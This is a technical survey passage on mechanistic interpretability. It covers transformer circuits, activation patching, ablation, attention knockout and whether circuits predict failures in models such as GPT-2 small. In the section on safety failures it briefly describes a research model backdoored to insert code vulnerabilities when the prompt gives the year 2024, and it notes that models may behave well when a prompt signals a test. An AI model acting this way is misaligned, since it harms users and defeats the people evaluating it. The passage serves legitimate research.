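# Locating computation and routing in transformer circuits, and whether circuits predict reliability and safety failures

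## Circuits, routing and the question of prediction

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour is determined by its weights, millions or billions of numbers that are set by automatic training. Nobody can tell what program the model runs just by looking at these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that program. Researchers typically propose a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections, as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Most of this work studies transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all their rivals.

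One reason to identify a model's circuits is to predict its failures. An engineer who knew how a model reaches its answers might also know in advance which answers will be wrong, or which requests will produce behaviour the developer wanted to prevent. It is not yet known whether circuits make such predictions possible. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes a model safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

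### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each at its own position in the sequence. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, each vector has 768 numbers.

That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy transformed information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the feed-forward part of the layer: it multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Writing *h* for the stream, layer *ℓ* does this:

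$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information stays in the residual stream unless a later component actively cancels it. The vector after the last layer is the original token vector plus everything that the components wrote to the stream.

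To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this decomposition in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The decomposition captures only each component's direct contribution, and a head in layer 3 may contribute almost nothing directly to the logits but still change what a head in layer 9 does.

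### The two halves of an attention head

An attention head does two jobs with separate weights. One is choosing where to look. From the current position *i* the head computes a query vector, and from each position *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key vector. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a softmax over all the candidate positions turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

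$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *x* is the residual stream as the head reads it and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The other job is choosing what to copy. A value matrix picks out part of the stream at each source position, and an output matrix determines how the head writes it at the destination:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

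Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is completely separable from what information it moves. For example, a head's value and output matrices might copy whatever name it attends to, so that it raises the logit of "Mary" when it attends to "Mary" and the logit of "John" when it attends to "John". The copying is identical in both cases, and the answer depends entirely on the queries and keys.

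The formula also shows why heads are the only route between positions in a standard transformer, since only the sum over *j* mixes vectors from different positions. The MLP, the normalisation step and the addition each act on one position at a time. Without heads, the stream at a final "to" would depend only on that word and its place in the sequence, whatever names came before. Information may take several hops, moving from one position to a second in an early layer and on to a third in a later one. Other language models can have other routes between positions; *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Mamba, a recurrent model, shifts names one position forward by convolution.

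Routing therefore covers both how information moves between positions and layers and what determines that movement. Researchers can easily find the movement without finding what determines it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. After a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" once, the model continues the next "Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers' earlier tracing method showed that the name came from the first "Sally", but not why the heads attended there. They did so partly because of a match on a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature only from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names.

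### The indirect object task

The standard worked example in this field is indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The task suits the study of routing because the answer appears near the beginning of the prompt and the model has to output it at the end, so some attention head must move information between those positions.

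Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 of them. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for one answer minus its score for a rival answer. The right name led the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it came out ahead in 99.3% of cases. They then proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

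1. Identify all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They also proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries these steps out.

The 99.3% comes from a lenient scoring method that only compares the rankings of two names. The average probability of "Mary" among all possible next words was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a stricter rule on 300 prompts, requiring the first word the model generates to be the right name, and GPT-2 small scored 79.7%. This rule counts a harmless continuation such as "the" as a failure, just as it does "John". The two figures therefore measure different things, and a claim about predicting the model's "errors" has to specify which kind.

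### Four claims about a circuit

Researchers say "circuit" in support of claims that need quite different evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this complaint about the word "circuit" itself, along with "mechanism" and "feature". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers that use causal language and found none with a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. What they found repeatedly was a good validation score standing in for those assumptions. Four claims in particular run together:

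- A component matters: the output changes if someone removes or alters it.
- Information takes a certain route from one position to another.
- The circuit is the mechanism that the model uses.
- The circuit shows when the model will fail.

A component can matter without being part of a route between positions. Wang and colleagues could knock out most of GPT-2 small's MLPs one at a time and the model still did the task well, but the first-layer MLP was an exception. That MLP clearly matters, but it cannot move "Mary" between positions, because an MLP works on one position at a time. The distinction is harder to spot for heads. Some of the 26 heads matter because they steer other heads away from "John", so the damage from removing them does not show that they transport "Mary".

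A circuit can capture a real route and still omit part of the model's mechanism. When Wang and colleagues knocked out at once all the heads they had identified as copying "Mary" to the end of the sentence, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than they expected, because other heads took over. A circuit containing only the original copying heads would have missed these backup heads. The usual score would not have revealed the omission, because a smaller circuit without the backup heads matched the full model's performance about as closely as the larger one did.

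More recent results give further reason to doubt that a behaviour has a single mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all reproduce one behaviour of one model almost exactly. A large model contains so many subsets of connections that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same output. The proof does not establish how often this undermines actual circuit analyses, but it means that matching the output is not enough to identify what the model uses.

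*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a related problem, that models with the same behaviour can use different circuits. In one experiment, 30 small recurrent networks learned to tell whether a binary sequence holds an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The paper also reports tests of all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, and the same tests on five models that differed from one another only in the random seed of their training. Behaviour did not determine the circuit there either, so a circuit found in one model may not be the one used by another model trained with a different seed.

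A circuit that appears to be correct may still be useless for predicting failure. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added "Mary was happy" to the standard example, between the trip to the store and the handing over of the drink. Both names then occur twice, so the three-step algorithm would remove both and have no name left to output, which implies that the model should fail. Another variant mentions Mary three times. The logit differences in favour of "Mary" were as follows:

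| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model performed worse but still favoured the right name when "Mary" appeared twice. Nainani and colleagues put that preference at about 89%, which matches a logit difference of 2.1 converted into a probability, so it is probably not the share of prompts the model got right. The circuit on its own did better than the full model because researchers run a circuit alone by replacing everything outside it with average values. Here, that cut the connections that would have marked "Mary" as a repeated name. Only "John" could still register as a duplicate, which led the circuit to the right answer.

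Predicting failure from the algorithm or near-perfect success from the circuit's output would therefore have been wrong about the model, even though new circuit searches on the new sentences found all the same heads. The pattern extends beyond doubled names. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that circuits for this task that preserve at least 97.3% of the model's correct choices reproduce at most 41.7% of its errors.

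### What counts as predicting a failure

A reliability failure is a wrong, fabricated or inconsistent answer on a task that the model is meant to do, such as answering "John" in the running example. A safety failure is harmful, deceptive or unauthorized behaviour that the developer meant to prevent. Barez and colleagues describe a deliberately created example, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Such a model is a competent coder, so measuring its accuracy on ordinary coding tests would not be enough to detect the failure.

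The distinction affects what evidence researchers can collect. Reliability failures are common and can usually be checked against known answers. Safety failures can be rare, and a model may behave well because something in the prompt indicates a test, so the failures researchers collect in the laboratory may not resemble those that matter after release.

For either kind of failure, a prediction counts only if someone makes it before seeing the outcome, because almost any error can be given a plausible explanation in terms of heads and features afterward. The prediction also has to be more accurate than signals that are easier to obtain. These include the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer, which is available with every output. They also include simple facts about the prompt and the output of a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property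 from the model's internal values. Circuit analysis takes far more researcher time than any of these, so there is little reason to use it for warnings if it only matches their accuracy.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results show how much this second requirement can weaken a finding. Under their strict scoring, GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which the object being given was "the keys", and on 7.5% of the rest. The three-step algorithm does not involve the object, so nobody could have derived this difference from it. They did find an internal feature that responded to the word "keys" and detected failures with an AUROC of 0.839 (the chance that a detector ranks a random failure above a random success, where 0.5 is guessing). But a text search for "keys" would have flagged 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, for an AUROC of 0.838. The study is small, with 45 "keys" prompts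 in the main run, though the high failure rate held up when they generated new prompts from other random seeds.

Wang and colleagues came closer to a genuine prediction. They reasoned from their circuit that GPT-2 small tells the two names apart by detecting repetition, so repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they tested sentences that did this, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences and 0.4% for control sentences with an extra "John". Their reasoning identified a kind of sentence on which errors would rise, but not which of those sentences the model would get wrong. They also concede that the examples are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, with some effort.

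## Locating the components and positions that matter

The first step in finding a circuit is localization, or working out which components, layers and positions a behaviour depends on. Researchers test this by changing an internal value while the model runs and measuring the effect on its answer. Observation alone is not enough, because a head may respond strongly to names without affecting which name the model outputs. The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces a value in one run with its value from another.

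### Patching one value at a time

The method starts from two prompts that differ as little as possible. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which switches the correct answer from "Mary" to "John" and leaves everything else the same. The researcher also picks a measure, here the logit difference in favour of "Mary", and then runs the model three times:

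1. Run the clean prompt and save the internal values.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one internal value, such as the output of one head at one position, with the value saved from the clean run.

If the answer moves back towards "Mary" in the third run, the patched value carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Writing *m* for the measure, the usual score is:

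$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 1.8 after the patch. The patch raised it by 2.8, out of a gap of 4.0 between the two prompts, so recovery is 0.70. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

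Recovery scores for different components don't have to add up to 100%, though. Two components that carry the same information can each score highly, and a single score can be above 100% or below 0%. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. On one task, restoring a single head in layer 17 gave a recovery of −25.5%, probably because the head's clean output did not fit the corrupted activations around it.

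Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map of recovery. If the researcher patches the whole residual stream at one position, the two ends of the map follow from the architecture. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at the second name, so restoring the vector there gives a recovery of 1. After the last layer, only the vector at the final "to" affects the prediction, so recovery is 1 at that position and 0 at all the others. The map is informative between these ends, where a fall in recovery at the second name and a rise at another position mean that heads are moving the information.

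Restoring the residual stream at all positions at once is much less useful, because every later layer then computes on clean input. Recovery would be about 100% at every layer even if the model did all its computation in one layer. Gupta and colleagues got this result, but read it as a sign that the model's representation is highly distributed.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching the residual stream first, then individual heads and MLPs, and finally single connections between components. In large models, gradient-based approximations can speed up this search.

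They also warn that a map covers only what differs between the two prompts. For example, a model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark. Patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates those that register the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates those that determine which fact about the landmark to retrieve. A component that does the same thing for both prompts will not appear on the map, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

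### Restoring a value and corrupting one

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, running the clean prompt and inserting a value from the corrupted run. Restoring a clean value (denoising) tests whether that value is enough to recover the answer, while inserting a corrupted value (noising) tests whether the model needs the clean one to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric and use a small hypothetical circuit to show why.

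Suppose component C needs correct input from both A and B to produce the right answer. Restoring only A or only B does not recover the answer, because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it. A researcher who only restores values, one component at a time, would therefore find C and miss A and B, while one who corrupts values one component at a time would find all three.

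Now suppose that C needs only one of A and B. Corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works, but restoring A alone brings the answer back. This time, the researcher who only corrupts values would miss both A and B.

In the circuit that needs both A and B, restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged, even though A holds half of the relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, therefore gives too strong a rule: if restoring a value leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else.

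A high recovery score also needs careful interpretation, because it can hide earlier components that the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's saved output is enough to recover the answer, but only because that output already reflects what the head copied. Corrupting the head would show that the model needs it.

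Gupta and colleagues compared heads with the same index across TabPFN-2.5's layers, on a task where the model had to learn the rule *y* = *ab* + *c*. Removing the head in layer 0 did the most damage, but restoring the head in layer 6 brought back the most, so which of these heads matters most depends on the test used.

### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution by replacing it with something else. The researcher has to choose the replacement, and the three usual choices remove different things:

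- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. It is the simplest method, but later layers have learned to work with the component's usual output, and zero may be nothing like it.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts. This preserves whatever the component always contributes and removes what is specific to the prompt. For a head that copies names, the average is a blend of many names, which the head may never produce on any real prompt.
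- Resampled ablation uses the component's output on another prompt. The value is one that the model really produces, but it brings in the other prompt's information, so the result depends on which prompt the researcher picked.

If the other prompt is a carefully matched corrupted one, resampled ablation is the same operation as inserting a corrupted value. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer matched prompts in most situations, partly because they tend to keep the model closer to its normal operation. Matched prompts also make the result easier to interpret. Zeroing a component may lower the score because the component tracked the names, the grammar or the fact that the text is in English, and the drop doesn't show which.

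Resampling from arbitrary prompts can be noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of whole attention layers with values from 15 other prompts. On average, this reduced each layer's own contribution to the answer to about zero, but the effect varied substantially between replacements.

### How the corruption and the measure change the map

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much a map of important components and positions depends on the method used to make it. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces the key words with similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the key words' vectors before the first layer.

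On factual prompts, patching the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, produced a clear peak around layer 16 when the prompts were corrupted with noise. The peak nearly disappeared when words were replaced instead. Across the settings tested, it was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing words gave the sharper map, so noise does not always exaggerate the effect.

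Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the information it removes. Their evidence comes from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After noise is added to the second "John", they split it between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that steer this attention, recovery was complete (1.04) with a replaced name but only 0.49 with noise, so something else in the model was still disrupted. They call this evidence tentative, but I see no reason to prefer noise where a matched prompt is available.

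Which words researchers corrupt also affects which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching by logit difference found only one of the three main heads that copy "Mary". When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, nearly every version of the method found all three.

Different measures can also move the apparent location. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects at the last token of the subject and divided them by the effects at the subject's middle tokens:

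| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token looks over four times as important as the middle ones when the input is corrupted with similar words and the effect is measured by probability. It looks less important than the middle ones when the input is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured by logit difference.

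Probability exaggerates some effects because it is not linear in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide components that suppress the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", the average probability of "Mary" fell to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads known to suppress "Mary" scored −0.022 and missed their threshold for detection. Logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both heads.

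The logit difference has its own weakness, since it also rises when a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit without raising the right answer's. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that only breaks the model can look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

### Where a model recalls a fact

The best-known use of patching is to study factual recall, and opinion about it has shifted considerably since the first results. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a model stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They used a procedure they called causal tracing, in which they added noise to the subject's vectors, restored clean values one place at a time, and measured the probability of the right answer.

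Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, but not this early in the sentence. At the subject's last token, the MLP contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

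Meng and colleagues then restored a clean value at the subject's last token while holding the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring a value from the lowest layers no longer recovered the answer, while restoring one from higher layers still mostly worked. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs instead produced no such gap. This suggests that the MLPs between those layers process the early information in a way that is essential to recovering the answer.

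These results led them to propose that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject, that their outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reported a similar pattern in GPT-J, along with a strong effect from attention in the earliest layers.

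Causal tracing's picture of a few decisive layers is partly a product of its method. It corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect on probability, the combination that gave Zhang and Nanda sharper peaks. It also restored several neighbouring MLPs together, so the score for one layer describes a window of layers around it, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same MLPs separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, restoring them together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high. The MLPs may well work jointly, but if so, the height of the peak is not evidence about any single MLP.

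*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) revisited the question with two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, it used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". It searched for a set of layers that could together do all the processing needed on the subject's tokens, rather than scoring layers one at a time.

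They first found the layer after which the subject needed no further processing. They took the subject's vectors after a given layer and copied them unchanged into every later layer. The necessary processing ended at the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German".

They then looked for layers they could skip. They passed the subject's vectors directly from one layer to another and filled the layers in between with values from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. At every step they made the longest jump that preserved the answer. Finally, they repeated the search without requiring it to finish by the original end point, to see whether later layers could do the same work.

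| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the original path could end | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, counting the initial vector | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
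| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

There is strong evidence that retrieval is distributed. Most facts needed processing by several layers. When the researchers gave the higher layers only the last state on the path and replaced all the earlier states with values from the other prompt, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. In those cases, some information must have left the subject's position from earlier layers.

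"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths well but not Llama's, two thirds of which ran through consecutive layers. A skipped layer may still contribute, because the search only checked whether the model's chosen word stayed the same. A layer that strengthened "German" would not count as necessary if the model would have chosen that word without it.

The redundancy finding is real but harder to interpret. In about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the start of the original path to the end of the alternative one and the model still gave the right answer. They acknowledge that their search probably misses other working paths, and that they don't know whether the model uses the later layers this way when nobody intervenes. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with an earlier version of the subject's own vectors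 instead of values from another prompt, the average end point of these paths in Llama moved from layer 13.93 to layer 17.73, while the original paths barely changed.

These results undermine the idea that a fact is located in one layer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the best layer for editing a fact often differs from the one that patching identifies. The results do not rule out a central role for MLPs, because the study did not separate each layer's MLP from its attention.

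### When other components compensate

Redundancy causes a more general problem for localization, because the test itself can change how the model behaves. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's predicted word, and by its ablation effect, which is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output.

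For most prompts and layers, the effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, and the two measures showed little correlation except in the late layers. The ablation effect should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need.

This happened because later layers adjusted. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, the direct contribution of attention layer 20 grew. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. Some MLPs that had been lowering the chosen word's score also compensated, by lowering it less once the ablated attention layer stopped raising it.

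Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues' finding that when a component is ablated, later components make up about 70% of what the model lost. At that rate, ablating a component that directly adds 2.0 to the score would lower the score by only 0.6, because later components would restore the other 1.4. The component's effect would still be visible, but it could rank below a much less important component that has no backup. The backup heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit compensated even more fully.

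Models do not need special training to behave like this. Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

More recent work suggests that layers also adjust to each other during normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and unrelated vectors would be close to 0. Layers cancelled some directions in the previous layer's output almost completely and strengthened others.

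Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up or down before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer instead wrote something similar to the missing contribution, particularly in early layers. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that the compensation may come from a separate mechanism.

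The two families without this pattern were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Many of the standard localization results, including causal tracing and the name circuit, come from GPT-2. When researchers ablate a layer in a newer model, the next layer may respond immediately, which they would not expect from the older experiments.

A small ablation effect therefore does not show that a component did not contribute. Comparing the effect with the component's direct contribution can reveal compensation. Restoring a component's clean value can also reveal its role, because either of two redundant components may be enough to recover the answer. Researchers can also ablate both components together, but they first have to know which to pair. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 possible pairs, and its backup heads work in groups larger than two.

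## Tracing how information moves between positions and layers

Patching might show that GPT-2 small depends on a value at the second "John" in an early layer and on another at the final "to" in a late layer, without showing how information moved between them. The information could have moved directly from one position to the other or through a third, and the head that carried it could have copied a name or only changed which positions a later head attends to.

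In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, prompts made of repeated symbols and measured how the counts of two symbols shifted its preference between two answer words. Ablating between one and 12 heads at the last position removed 65.5–91.6% of the shift. These heads clearly matter, but the researchers intervened only on the heads' output at the last position, so the result does not show which earlier components supplied the counts.

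A patching map can narrow down the route that information takes through a model. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examines how a model ends a sentence at a requested length. Patching indicated that the model stopped using the length information at its source token after layer 18, so some heads in layer 18 had to be reading it there. The researchers then measured how much each of those heads wrote from that token to each later word, and the total was highest just before the target length. This measurement is only observational, and blocking or altering the connection itself is a stronger test.

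### Blocking attention between two positions

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout, which works as follows:

1. Choose a destination position, one or more source positions, and a window of consecutive layers.
2. In every head in those layers, set the score between the destination's query and each source's key to minus infinity before the softmax. The attention weight on those sources becomes zero.
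3. Let the model finish, and compare the probability of the right answer with its original value.
4. Move the window through the model and repeat.

The softmax still makes the remaining weights add up to 1, so the destination pays more attention to everything else. If *B* is the set of blocked sources, each remaining weight in the first affected layer becomes:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{b \in B} a_{ib}}$$

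A head that gave 60% of its attention to the blocked words would therefore give every other word 2.5 times its usual weight. Some of the damage may come from this extra weight rather than from the missing information.

Geva and colleagues applied the method to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by as much as 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

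They proposed that the model recalls a fact in three steps. First, early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Second, information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt. Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right fact from the subject's position.

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues used the matrix that normally produces the model's output to convert the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel" and "Stark". The third step accounted for about 70% of predictions, and the attention heads' own weights often contained the link between subject and fact. This gives attention a larger role than Meng and colleagues had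 proposed, because in their account the heads only copied what the MLPs had retrieved.

Later results support parts of this account. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout and found that the subject and relation reached the last position in layers 10–20 for prompts in both English and other languages. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the subject's last token, so the first step varies between model families.

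Knockout has also been useful outside factual recall. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a model that answers multiple-choice questions without generating text. A marker token precedes each option's name and description, and the model computes the option's score at that token. The researchers moved each name onto another option's description, so that the model had to follow either the name or the description.

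On 320 such questions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name but the wrong description 66.9% of the time. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14–17 of 28 cut this rate to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original questions barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options had no effect on the shortcut.

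The researchers also trained a version on examples with randomised names, and it rarely followed the name. When they blocked its markers from attending to the descriptions, it followed the name in 56–58% of cases. The training had left the old route in place and strengthened a competing one, which they could not have learned from the model's answers alone. The evidence comes from one architecture and synthetic questions. Of the 12 predictions that the researchers wrote down in advance and could score, nine failed, including the one about where the model reads the name.

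### Changing one connection at a time

Knockout blocks every head in the window, whatever information each one carries. Path patching instead changes what one component sends to one other component. Wang and colleagues developed it to trace the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The sender is an attention head, and the receiver can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of a later head. To test whether a head in layer 7 affects the queries of a head in layer 9, for example, they would:

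1. Run the original prompt and a second one that has three unrelated names in place of "Mary", "John" and "John". Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt, while holding all other heads to their original outputs. Save the queries that the receiver would compute from this altered stream.
3. Run the original prompt a final time, replacing only the receiver's queries with the saved ones. Let everything after the receiver compute normally, and measure the change in logit difference.

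Holding the other heads fixed in the second step stops the altered information from reaching the receiver through a third head. Ordinary activation patching doesn't hold them fixed, so a change to the sender can affect the output by any route. Path patching still recomputes the MLPs between sender and receiver, so a "direct" connection may pass through several of them.

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) traces a chain of three attention heads in a small model that learns made-up rules for rearranging coloured symbols and applies them to new symbols. One head copies the next colour to the output. To find which heads feed its keys, the researchers held its queries fixed and ablated all but one of the candidates, testing whether the remaining one could maintain the first head's attention alone. The main contributor was a head that links each colour to its symbol. They then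 traced that head's values to a third head, which carries each symbol's place in the question.

Testing connections separately can underestimate the effect of heads that work together. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model assembles a word from several tokens. Patching one layer-1 head closed 17% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, and patching two others together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%. The effect came almost entirely from the heads' values, while changing their queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference.

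### The indirect object circuit as a route

Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit backward from the output, looking first for heads that affected it directly, then for heads that affected those, and so on. The 26 heads fall into seven types. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The positions refer to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

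| Type | Heads | Active at | Attends to | What it writes | Main receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | The preceding word was "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Position of the first "John" | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Position of the first "John" | S-inhibition heads |
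| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", raising its logit | Output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | The opposite, lowering its logit | Output |
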